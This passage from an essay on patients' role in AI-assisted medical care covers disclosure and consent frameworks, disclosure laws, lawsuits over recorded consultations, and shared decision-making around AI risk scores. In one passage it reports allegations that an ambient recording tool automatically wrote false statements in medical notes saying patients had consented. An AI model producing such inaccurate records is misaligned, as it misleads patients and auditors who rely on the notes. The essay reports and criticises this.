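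These two remarks can fit together, because a patient can want software to protect him from a doctor's prejudice and still not want to be left alone with a machine. The patient is too optimistic about the software, which can learn prejudice from its data, as a technical expert pointed out in the same workshop. But his hope shows that patients don't always see the human as protecting their dignity.

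Another participant worried that a patient told he had a 75% chance of Parkinson's might think his life was over, with possibly fatal consequences. A human supervisor who checks the number but never speaks to the patient would not address this risk. The project recruited participants through a member's contacts, and all of them spoke English and had a basic understanding of AI, so people who know or trust AI less may feel differently.

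Horvath and Lorincz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care*, interviewed 20 experts based in Hungary, including doctors, managers, lawyers and people from industry, about what makes AI-assisted care more or less humane. They did not interview anyone as a patient. The experts thought AI could make care more humane by taking over paperwork and putting medical documents into plain language. But they worried that hospitals mostly buy AI to cut costs, and that consultations would become shorter. One warned that private patients who get little time with the doctor will be dissatisfied "even if the results are good".

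The interviews suggest that AI may not give doctors more time for patients. Software may save a doctor ten minutes of paperwork, but her manager decides whether she spends them with the same patient or sees another one. Horvath and Lorincz sort what their experts described into 20 factors, of which 8 concern national policy and infrastructure, 5 the institution, and 7 individual behaviour. A hospital can't control all of these, but it does control how appointments are scheduled.

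Studies of feelings and opinions can show that something has gone wrong, and they are the best evidence of whether patients feel seen and heard, but they can't establish that a hospital respects dignity in the other senses. A patient may feel respected by a doctor who is kind to her but misleads her about what the software found. A patient who has learned to expect little may report that everything was fine. Some of the unease about AI may also come from its novelty, and could fade without any change in how hospitals treat people.

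### How an assessor could tell

An assessor should start with cases in which the patient contradicted the software, and check whether anyone looked into what the patient said and whether it changed the decision. If a hospital has used a risk score on thousands of people and has no record of a patient being right when the score was wrong, it is more likely that staff aren't listening to patients, or aren't recording what they say, than that the score is always right.

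She can also speak to the clinician and the patient separately, soon after an appointment, and ask each to explain the decision. If neither can say more than that the computer flagged something, nobody has given the patient a reason. If the clinician gives a good reason but the patient has never heard it, the clinician is overseeing the AI competently but not yet treating the patient as someone to reason with.

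An assessor can examine how the hospital measures success. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report Oliva's criticism that people judge opioid scoring a success when prescriptions fall, regardless of whether patients end up in untreated pain, turn to illegal drugs or kill themselves. A hospital that takes dignity seriously would follow up the patients it refused opioids. If managers promised that AI would free up time for patients, the assessor can also compare the length of appointments before and after its introduction, since shorter appointments would mean the promise was not kept.

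Surveys of dignity need particular care in choosing who to ask. For *Patients’ perception of dignity in an Italian general hospital*, Ferri, Muzzalupo and Di Lorenzo (2015) gave a 15-item questionnaire to 100 inpatients in Modena, excluding people with mental illness, people who did not speak Italian and anyone who had stayed three days or less. These limits make a study easier to run, but a hospital that copied them would miss many of the patients staff are most likely to disbelieve or ignore. Surveying only inpatients would also miss everyone the software had turned away before admission.

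Complaints can mislead in the same way. If patients with darker skin at the skin-lesion hospital have more missed cancers than other patients but complain less, the assessor shouldn't conclude that they are satisfied. She should find some of them and ask what they didn't tell the dermatologist.

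## Telling patients about AI and asking for consent

A patient who doesn't know that software was involved can't dispute a risk score or ask what her dermatologist thought of the software's result. Most of what patients might contribute to oversight therefore depends on telling them about the software, which hospitals tend to treat as paperwork. "Telling patients" can mean three different acts.

A general notice is a statement on a website, poster or leaflet that the hospital uses AI, and patients aren't asked to reply. Individual disclosure means telling a patient that a particular program is being used in her care. Asking for consent means letting her refuse, in which case the hospital must do something different. In the invented skin-lesion hospital, writing a notice would take an afternoon. Disclosure would add a sentence or two to 10,000 conversations a year, and consent would also require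 another way to assess patients who decline.

### What patients know and what doctors report

In June 2026, the polling organisation Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 16% said yes to the best of their knowledge, 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. A few months earlier, the American Medical Association had announced that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The two surveys measure different things, so the gap between these figures doesn't show that doctors are hiding AI from most of their patients.

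The 81% also includes physicians who may not use AI. According to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians used at least one of 17 listed kinds of AI, and another 9% were uncertain which kinds their practice offered. The report labels the combined figure "awareness or use", which the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, shortens to "use". The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis.

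The AMA survey counts a doctor as a user however few of her patients are affected. If 72% of doctors each used AI for one patient in ten, a survey of doctors would put AI use at 72%, but only about 7% of patients would have had AI in their care. The share of patients could also be higher than the share of doctors, because patients see several doctors and pass through hospital systems that none of those doctors chose. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) cites federal data showing that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. Pew's 16% covers only the AI use that patients are aware of. Neither survey measures how many patients had AI in their care, but the 46% who don't know are a good reason to tell people more.

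Most people want providers to tell them when AI is used in their care. In the Pew survey, 72% called this extremely or very important. About 80% wanted to hear about AI that analyses scans, makes diagnoses or explains lab results, 72% about AI that takes notes and 56% about AI that schedules appointments. Physicians care less about such rules. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, they put clear liability rules first and requirements for consent and disclosure last.

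It's easy to tell a pollster that you want more information, but some patients feel differently when they think about a doctor they trust. One participant in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion. A hospital can't fully satisfy both men, but a short disclosure with more detail on request will bother the first very little.

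### Choosing between notice, disclosure and consent

*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, JAMA, 2025) offers a framework for deciding what to tell patients about AI tools that a human oversees. As Ashoo quotes it, the duty to notify depends on how serious the physical risk is and how much meaningful opportunity patients have to act on the information. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* adds that Mello and colleagues oppose disclosing every tool because it would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

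Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*. Their "disclosure" is what this section calls a general notice. "Assent" is a simple yes or no, like the one a nurse gets before inserting a drip. "Informed consent" is the full discussion that comes before surgery. They based the tiers partly on interviews with 20 members of patient advisory councils in one American hospital network. In the accompanying survey, members strongly agreed that patients should know how AI is used in their care (4.48 out of 5) but were lukewarm about a right to opt out (3.33). Nearly all were white and 81% had a degree, so other patients may want something different.

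Combining the two proposals gives a procedure that a hospital can apply to each tool before it goes into use.

1. Establish how far the tool shapes the decision. If it doesn't affect anyone's diagnosis, treatment or place in the queue, and doesn't capture what patients say, a general notice is enough. Otherwise the hospital should tell each patient.
2. Estimate how much risk the tool adds, compared with the care the patient would get without it. Loss of privacy and errors in the medical record count as well as physical harm.
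3. Ask what the patient could do with the information. If the risk is more than slight and she could choose another route, the hospital should ask for her consent before using the tool. If there is no other route, it should tell her so plainly instead of asking a question to which she can only say yes. If the risk is also serious, it should reconsider whether to use the tool at all.

| Tool | Effect on the decision | Added risk | What the patient could do | What the hospital should do |
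|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Large, and decisive if it discharges patients alone | A missed cancer or a needless biopsy | See a dermatologist instead, report changes in the mole | Seek informed consent before taking the photograph |
| Scheduling software | None, if it only finds a free slot | Slight | Telephone the clinic | Post a general notice |
| Recording software | Indirect, through the notes | Loss of privacy, errors in the record | Ask the doctor to write the notes | Ask for a yes or no at each visit |

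For the skin-lesion tool, this agrees with NICE's and NHS England's advice on DERM. When staff ask for consent, "We use AI to help assess your mole" is true, but hardly anyone could make a decision based on it. If the hospital lets the software discharge patients on its own, the person taking the photograph could say: "Out of 500 patients like you, about 10 have skin cancer. The program finds 9 of them and misses 1. If it clears your mole, no doctor will look at the picture, so come back if the mole changes. You can see a dermatologist instead, but the wait is six weeks." Saying this takes under half a minute. Staff should also tell patients with dark skin that there is little evidence on how well the program works for them.

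The wait matters because the second step is to compare the software with the real alternative. If patients who decline it would wait three months for a diagnosis, the software may well be safer, and a warning that mentions only its errors would mislead them.

A hospital only needs to notify patients about a program that finds the next free appointment. If the hospital also lets the program predict who will miss an appointment and double-book those patients, it affects how long they wait and how much of the doctor's time they get, so a notice is no longer enough. This change can happen without anybody realizing it. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, cites research in which systems for allocating medical resources put white patients ahead of others. Telling patients about a program with this bias wouldn't make it fair,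 so the hospital has to fix it or stop using it.

The second step has to account for more than physical risk. Software that records conversations and drafts notes will rarely injure anyone directly, but it may send a conversation about an abortion or an addiction to a company's servers. Stein and colleagues put these tools in their assent tier because of this privacy risk and because transcription errors can affect later care. If a patient refuses, the doctor can easily write the notes as before.

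Stein and colleagues would require full consent for any system highly prone to automation bias, yet they expect most systems to need only a notice. This is a weak point in their framework, because automation bias is common in ordinary decision support and the rule, taken literally, would require full consent for much of it. A hospital should use its own data on how often reviewers catch the software's errors to decide whether a system needs full consent.

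### What a reasonable patient would want to know

American courts decide what doctors must disclose by asking whether a fact is "material" to the patient's decision. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and Canterbury became paralysed after the operation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. To win damages, a patient must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that a reasonable person who knew of it would have decided differently.

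Not every state follows *Canterbury*. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some states instead require physicians to disclose what a reasonable physician would. Few physicians now tell patients about decision support, so that standard mostly protects the current practice of not mentioning it. The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), which also requires doctors to disclose anything they should know would matter to the particular patient.

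No court has settled how these tests apply to AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says there is little case law and current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases. There is some evidence that the use of AI is material. Stanford Health Policy's summary of the JAMA article (2025) cites surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI. But an uncomfortable patient may still accept the treatment, and the test for damages is what a reasonable person would have done. A woman whose melanoma the software missed would find it hard to prove that a reasonable person would have chosen differently if her only alternative had been a long wait.

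In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a student Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Disclosure Rule". The Note opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez argues that the software's role was a material fact, whatever its error rate. Courts already treat who is involved in a patient's care as relevant to her autonomy when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading.

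Under the rule, providers would have to tell the individual patient about AI once it is more than a background tool and plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. They wouldn't have to ask for consent, explain how the AI works, let the patient veto it or offer care without it. Rodriguez would introduce the rule through professional guidance, hospital governance, regulatory labels and decision aids for patients.

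The comparison with surgeons is good but imperfect. A patient who learns that a trainee will operate can object before the operation, but Rodriguez's rule gives the MRI patient no veto, so the disclosure may not change anything about her scan. It could still be useful, because she could ask whether a radiologist had looked at the images or seek a second opinion. Timing therefore matters, and a disclosure that arrives with the result should also include whom to ask.

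The line between a background tool and a meaningful participant is hard to draw. Some radiology programs only move urgent scans to the top of the list, which affects when the radiologist looks at them and perhaps how carefully. Hospitals could draw the line more clearly by measuring how often clinicians reach a different conclusion without the software. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned so many of DERM's discharges that it is plainly more than a background tool there.

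### The case against a duty to disclose

Hatherley makes the fullest argument against requiring clinicians to tell patients when they use AI. He considers only decision-support systems that are "locked", meaning they don't keep learning after approval. He rejects four arguments for disclosure, based on risk, rights, materiality and autonomy.

On risk, he argues that hospitals should fix, restrict or reject unreliable software. Asking patients to accept the danger moves responsibility away from the people who could reduce it. He also sees a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases. He is right about software that isn't ready for use, but good software makes errors too. The invented hospital's program might be the best available and still miss 20 cancers a year. Doctors routinely tell patients about the risks that remain after everyone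 has done their job.

The argument from rights depends on patients having a right to refuse any use of AI. Hatherley thinks such a right is far too broad. Patients can have rational concerns about many things, including the way insurers manage their care, without having a right to refuse them all. A narrower argument for disclosure still holds, because even a patient who can't refuse the software needs to know about it to correct its data or question its result.

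Hatherley argues against materiality with a comparison borrowed from the law professor I. Glenn Cohen. Doctors don't disclose that they relied on vague memories of a lecture, or on how their last 30 patients fared, so he sees no reason to single out software. He adds that patients' preferences can't settle the matter, because in a homophobic society many patients might want to know whether their doctor is gay, and doctors would have no duty to tell them. Stein and colleagues reply that AI differs from a textbook or a colleague because clinicians often can't explain its output, the evidence that it helps is uneven, and it usually prompts an action that nobody requested. They also treat patients' stated wish to know as a strong reason for disclosure, but Hatherley's example undermines that inference.

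A patient's wish to be told about AI is more persuasive when it reflects a real difference in her care. Bridges (2024) argues in the *Virginia Law Review* that providers should disclose their reliance on AI during informed consent, because systems developed amid America's racial disparities in health will probably give people of colour worse care. A Black patient can reasonably distrust a program that developers tested mostly on white skin. Yet Pew found that white adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want disclosure of AI that affects medical decisions. The patients with most reason to know may not be the ones who ask most often, so hospitals shouldn't wait for patients to ask.

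The autonomy argument concerns values that developers build into software. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured treatments that extended life over those that preserved its quality. Hatherley thinks this does little harm if the doctor knows about the priority and discusses the options properly. He adds that telling patients about an opaque system doesn't make it easier to explain. This is a strong objection to telling patients only that AI was used, but a much weaker one to telling a cancer patient that the program ranks treatments by survival and asking whether that is her priority too.

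Hatherley warns that hospitals could use disclosure to protect themselves. A manager could buy poor software, have staff mention it to every patient and then claim that patients accepted the risk. He gives no example, but his warning is a reason to keep any record of disclosure separate from the question of who is liable.

He makes a good case against telling patients about every AI tool. His case is weaker when patients could act on the information, and it doesn't apply to software that discharges patients with no clinician involved, because he excludes such systems.

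### What the statutes require

Legislators have started to write disclosure duties of their own, and they disagree about what should trigger them.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI produces to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts appointment scheduling, billing, and any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" (statute quoted by Ashoo). This last exemption rests on the assumption that human review makes disclosure unnecessary. But the quoted text sets no standard for how careful the review must be, so a doctor who approves forty drafts in five minutes may exempt them all from the disclaimer, which may be the patients' only sign that AI wrote the messages. The law would probably not cover the skin-lesion program either, because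 that program labels photographs and triggers a standard letter rather than generating the message.

Texas goes further, and its Business and Commerce Code requires providers to disclose when an AI system is "used in relation to health care service or treatment". The rule took effect in January 2026. The passage Ashoo quotes has no exemption for human review, so Rodriguez's MRI patient would have a much better claim to be told in Texas. Another Texas law, SB 1188 of 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Neither rule gives patients a choice about whether the provider uses AI.

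An August 2025 Illinois law requires consent to the use of AI, but only in therapy. Licensed professionals who record or transcribe sessions may use AI to support them only if they first tell the client in writing which tool they will use and why, and the client agrees. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Travis Gilly points out that, under the law, accepting a general form with a line about AI among unrelated material expressly does not count as consent. He also notes that the law leaves physicians out of its definition of the professionals who must comply. A psychiatric nurse in Illinois therefore has to ask for consent, while a psychiatrist doing much the same work does not. Gilly adds that Texas expressly allows its public hospitals to use the kind of boilerplate line that Illinois rejects.

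The exemption matters because many people discuss anxiety, or have their antidepressants adjusted, at an ordinary GP appointment. Physicians may still have other duties under recording laws or general consent law, but patients would have no reason to guess that their protection depends on the qualifications of the person they are talking to.

In Italy, Article 7 of Law 132/2025 gives patients a right to know when AI is used in their care and reserves the final decision for medical professionals. The law doesn't require separate consent to the AI. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will oblige hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic software.

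A hospital that operates in several jurisdictions could follow the procedure above everywhere and then check for local additions, such as written consent in Illinois or the California disclaimer. This would be simpler than writing a different notice for each law.

### Asking to record a consultation

AI note-taking tools, which vendors call "ambient" documentation, record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. These tools are the most common reason hospitals have to ask patients about AI face to face. The best evidence on consent and most of the lawsuits also come from their use.

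Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians. They also surveyed 103 patients who had already experienced ambient documentation, using a commercial research app and paying each patient $30. After a brief description of the technology, 84 patients (81.6%) consented, but only 57 (55.3%) did after a longer version that disclosed the AI features, the data storage and the involvement of companies.

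A net 27 people withdrew their agreement once they knew more, about a third of those who had agreed. This suggests that some patients who agreed after reading the short version hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. The study can't show which detail put them off, because the longer text added several at once. Lawrence and colleagues also didn't randomise patients between the two texts, so some may have become suspicious simply because a second, longer explanation followed the first. The patients were responding to scenarios, and the group was young and highly educated, with an average age of 37.

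Concern about the vendor is the most likely reason patients declined. Of the 103 patients, 61 didn't want the vendor to have their data, and nearly all said it was important to know where the audio went and who could listen to it. If so, a hospital could raise the consent rate more honestly by changing its contract than by shortening the explanation. The contract could, for example, forbid the vendor to keep recordings or use them for its own products.

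Refusal rates in practice can be far lower than in surveys. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, which informed patients through signs or a spoken explanation. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses. Perhaps patients like the tools more in practice than in a survey. They may also know less about them, or find it awkward to object. One of the NYU clinicians asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A refusal rate near zero is therefore poor evidence that patients have made a choice.

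Some patients in the NYU survey said they would be more likely to censor themselves if the tool was recording: 35% about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A doctor would probably never notice what they left out. Mental health staff at Kaiser have also asked for more safeguards on a recording tool, according to CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept recording at routine visits and decline it for sensitive ones.

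They recommend asking patients twice, first in a message before the visit that explains how data is stored and who can access it, and again briefly in the room before recording starts. They would keep this consent separate from general consent to treatment. The message gives patients time to think, and the confirmation lets them change their minds once they know what they want to discuss. Patients in another survey, *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, would probably approve of being asked twice. Of 54 respondents, 24 wanted the doctor to ask every time the tool was used, and only 6 were content to answer once for all future visits.

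Doctors object that they don't have time to tell patients about AI and ask for consent. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for diagnostic AI that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician discloses the use of AI in one sentence, summarizes the tool's purpose and limits in 30 seconds, offers a link to more detail, and asks the patient to explain in her own words what the AI does. The patient can choose a human-only review without penalty. Nobody has tested the full procedure, but at 90 seconds per patient, the skin-lesion hospital would spend 250 hours a year on its 10,000 patients, half the time a dermatologist would need to read every photograph. A nurse or photographer could do most of this work.

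However, they suggest telling patients that the AI "will assist your clinician". That would be false in a service that discharges people without a clinician, so hospitals should check the wording against the pathway before using it.

Whether the law requires a hospital to ask for patients' consent depends heavily on where it is. CHCANYS (2025), which represents community health centres in New York, concluded that providers there do not need patients' consent to use these tools, though it advised telling them. Some providers simply post a notice in the waiting room. In a July 2026 update, CHCANYS reported that broader AI bills that might have affected the tools had not passed. California, by contrast, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording.

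That rule is central to the case against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. In *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025), Jose Saucedo says he learned only from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment with an app called Abridge. The notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. According to the lawsuit, Abridge inserted such statements automatically, and Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp declined to comment on the pending case.

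If Saucedo is right, the software wrote a false record that staff had asked for his consent. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that tracks such cases, lists a second California suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with a similar claim about false consent notes. An auditor who checks consent by reading the notes would find nothing wrong in either case. Hospitals should stop the tool from writing consent statements and have a person record the patient's answer separately.

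More suits followed in 2026. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Christina Washington and two other patients accuse the Californian providers Sutter Health and MemorialCare of recording consultations without informed consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports a claim that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings to improve its products. If the claim is true, consent to recording for clinical notes would not have covered that use.

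Patients may also struggle to find out what the tool recorded. A judge in Washington State held that exam-room audio is comparable to a doctor's handwritten notes and that patients have no right to it, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient who says the notes are wrong may therefore be unable to get the recording to prove it, even if it still exists. A hospital could promise access anyway, and should at least tell patients before the visit how long it keeps the audio.

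### How disclosure and consent go wrong

The easiest way to get a signature is to add a line about AI to the form that everyone signs at registration. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* calls this "front-door consent". Patients rarely read these long forms, and anyone who does can only accept the terms or go without care at that clinic. A signature on the form doesn't show that the patient knew a program would read her scan, so under the procedure above the form is only a general notice.

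A hospital can test its consent forms by asking 50 patients, as they leave, whether AI took part in their visit and whether they could have declined. If 48 signed the form but only 6 can answer correctly, the form isn't working. Li and colleagues suggest aiming for at least 80% of patients to understand what they were told. That threshold is arbitrary, but measuring understanding is better than counting signatures.

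Even clear disclosure may make patients feel less in control if it gives them no options. In the Pew survey, 53% of adults felt they had little or no say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that clinicians explain what a language model does, whether it sends patient information outside the institution, how much a human reviews its output and what remains uncertain. Patients could make requests based on each of these points, such as asking for a fuller review or a tool that keeps their data in the hospital. If the hospital can't meet any of these requests, staff should say so and give the patient the name of someone who will answer questions.

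The worst notices move work or blame onto the patient. A patient told that "AI can make mistakes, so please check your results" has no means of checking a biopsy report. Telling patients to keep watching a mole after DERM clears it is more reasonable, because they can see whether it changes. But they need to know which changes matter and have a quick way back to the clinic, and some can't see their own backs or have nobody to look for them. A hospital that relies on patients to notice missed cancers should count how many return, how long they wait and how many have cancer, because otherwise the notice protects the hospital more than the patient.

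## Reasoning with the patient in the consultation

Patients at the invented skin-lesion hospital consent before the software analyses their photographs. If it flags a mole, the patient sees a dermatologist, and the two of them have to decide what to do about the result. This appointment is the hospital's best chance to put the patient in the loop and to practise the co-reasoning that Salloch and Eriksen propose. The phrase "patient in the loop" has begun to appear beside the older "human in the loop", for example in the title of Walker's *A Patient-in-the-Loop Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025).

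### Six steps

1. Say what the software found and how sure it is. A patient who hears only that it flagged her mole may well assume she has cancer, so the dermatologist should add how many people with the same result turn out to have it.
2. Say what the clinician thinks, and why. She should give a reason that the patient can check by looking at the mole, and admit it if she disagrees with the software.
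3. Ask what the patient knows that the data lack. The software had one photograph to work from. The patient may know whether the mole has grown or bled, and whether her mother had melanoma.
4. Ask what matters to the patient. People feel differently about scars, waiting and time off work.
5. Decide together. The dermatologist sets out the medically reasonable options and says which one she would choose, given what she has just heard.
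6. Record the decision, the reasons for it and any disagreement.

The wording of the first step may affect how much weight people give the result. In the experiment *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 175 students played clinicians and sorted tissue samples for an imaginary disease with an AI's help. The researchers described the AI to some of them as 20% wrong, to others as 80% correct, and gave the rest no figure. Warning people about errors made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias. This task was very different from hearing about one's own mole, but a clinician can easily say that about 84 of every 100 people with a flag don't have cancer, as well as that about 16 do.

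Doctors relied on the third step long before they had software. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. Dermatology depends more on visual examination than most specialties do, so the history probably leads to the diagnosis less often there.

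A dermatologist might do better to ask about changes before she mentions the AI's flag. A frightened patient may remember growth that he would not otherwise have reported, which makes his answer less informative. If she has already told him, she can ask for evidence less open to suggestion, such as an old photograph.

### An invented appointment

A 52-year-old man who works for a removals company has a mole on his shoulder. "The program picked out your mole," the dermatologist tells him. "Of every 100 people it picks out, 15 or 16 have cancer." She has examined the mole through a magnifying lens and thinks the edge looks regular, though one side is darker than the other. She says that on this evidence alone she would photograph it again in three months. He asks why she wouldn't just take it out. She explains that most moles like his are harmless, and that removing it would leave a scar on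 a shoulder he uses all day.

The dermatologist asks the patient whether the mole has changed. He hasn't noticed anything, but his wife thinks it has grown, and on his phone he finds a beach photograph from last summer in which it is clearly smaller and all one colour. "Then I've changed my mind," the dermatologist says. "I'd take it out now." He worries most about money, because he can't lift furniture until the wound heals and his employer doesn't pay sick leave. He has a week's paid holiday starting in nine days, so they book the operation for the day before it. She records in her note that the software flagged the mole, that she first favoured waiting, that an old photograph showed growth, and that they both agreed to removal.

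How much the patient's report should have changed the clinician's estimate depends on how common such reports are among flagged patients with and without cancer. Based on the flag alone, the chance of cancer is 15.5%. Suppose that 60% of flagged patients with cancer report that the mole has changed, compared with 15% of those without cancer.

| Flagged patients | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
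|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| Report a change | 108 | 147 | 42.4% |
| Report no change | 72 | 833 | 8.0% |

A single question has separated patients with a two-in-five chance from patients with a one-in-twelve chance. How much the answer should change the estimate depends on the ratio of the two percentages, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here it is 60 ÷ 15, or 4. A dated photograph should have a higher ratio than a vague memory, because few patients with harmless moles would have one. The percentages are invented, but a hospital could find its own by asking every flagged patient the same question and comparing the answers with the biopsy results.

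The bottom row shows the danger of relying too much on the patient, since 72 of the 180 people with cancer noticed no change. A patient's statement that his mole has always looked the same is some evidence, but it is no reason to cancel the biopsy if the mole looks suspicious to the dermatologist.

### When the clinician and the software disagree

The removals worker's dermatologist was less worried than the software until she saw the photograph. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss three standard answers to such disagreements: the clinician should defer to the software, overrule it, or ask another doctor. They think each is sometimes right, but that a clinician first has to work out what the disagreement is about. She should also consider that both she and the software may be wrong, or that each may be partly right.

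In one example, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines allow either choice. The patient has had a bad experience with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding again.

A second doctor could check whether the first had misread the scan. But if both doctors accept the same facts and differ only over which danger to risk, a third medical opinion won't settle much, and the patient's view of the two dangers should count for a great deal. The doctor also needs to ask what happened last time, because a serious bleed on a low dose, for example, would be medical evidence that may not be in the data the program used.

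Sometimes the patient and the clinician still disagree at the end of the consultation. The removals worker might have refused the operation even after seeing the photographs side by side. Because the next doctor would learn almost nothing from a note that reads only "patient declined", the dermatologist should then record what she advised, why he declined, and what they agreed would make them reconsider, such as any growth at a check in six weeks.

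### Computer paternalism

The fourth step, asking what matters to the patient, can come too late if the software has already ranked the options. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) made this argument about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. Doctors used to decide what was best for patients without asking them, which ethicists call paternalism. McDougall feared that software would bring it back, because ranking treatments by survival gives survival priority before anyone has asked the patient what matters most.

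The best treatment can depend on how a patient values time with severe side effects. Suppose a cancer patient has two options. Treatment A would give her 30 months to live on average, 12 of them with severe side effects. Treatment B would give her 24 months on average, 2 of them with severe side effects. If a good month counts as 1 and a month with severe side effects is worth *w* to her, A is worth 18 + 12*w* good months and B is worth 22 + 2*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.4. If *w* is lower, B is better for her, even though she would die sooner on average. A program that ranks treatments by survival would put A first for every patient, which amounts to setting *w* at 1 without asking them.

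The obvious reply, close to Hatherley's, is that a ranking is only advice. The doctor can go through the list with the patient, who is free to choose the second treatment. McDougall considered and rejected a version of this reply. In her view, a patient's values should determine the ranking, whereas here the patient can only react to a list already ordered according to somebody else's values. She also worried that people would take the list for the right answer and not notice the value judgement in it.

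McDougall is right that the order matters, at least for some patients. A confident woman with a well-informed doctor will probably get treatment B if she wants it, but a tired woman who sees A in green and B in amber may think that choosing B means refusing proper care. Researchers could measure how many patients react like this by showing people the same options with and without the colours.

When a patient may not notice that an AI recommendation conflicts with their values, the doctor has to raise the conflict. Khan and Ewuoso (2024), in *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, imagine software that recommends a blood transfusion for anaemia, and ask which of the patient's values it took into account. A Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids transfusions, will usually object at once. But a patient who would give up six months of life to spend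 the rest of it at home may not realise that a recommendation assumes they would rather live longer.

### Rankings that follow the patient's values

McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" software, which would rank treatments by the patient's own priorities. She found a precedent in urban planning. The designers of a simulation for a city full of disputes decided that it shouldn't favour any group's values in advance. Each group stated its priorities, and the software assessed the plans against them.

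For the cancer patient, the program would need an estimate of *w*. Almost nobody could give one directly, but the doctor can ask in ordinary language: "Would you accept ten more months of severe side effects to live six months longer?" If she says no, the program should put B first. Her answer is a guess about an experience she hasn't had, so the doctor should ask again once treatment begins. An on-screen slider that updated the ranking to one decimal place would suggest far more precision than anyone's feelings about chemotherapy have.

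Even if a hospital can't change its software, its clinicians can use it differently. McDougall suggests that AI could prompt doctors and patients to discuss the goals of treatment. The doctor might hide the colours, show the two treatments side by side with the expected months of each kind, and ask the patient what she thinks of them. This requires the program to display the outcomes behind its ranking, and hospitals should insist on that when they buy the software.

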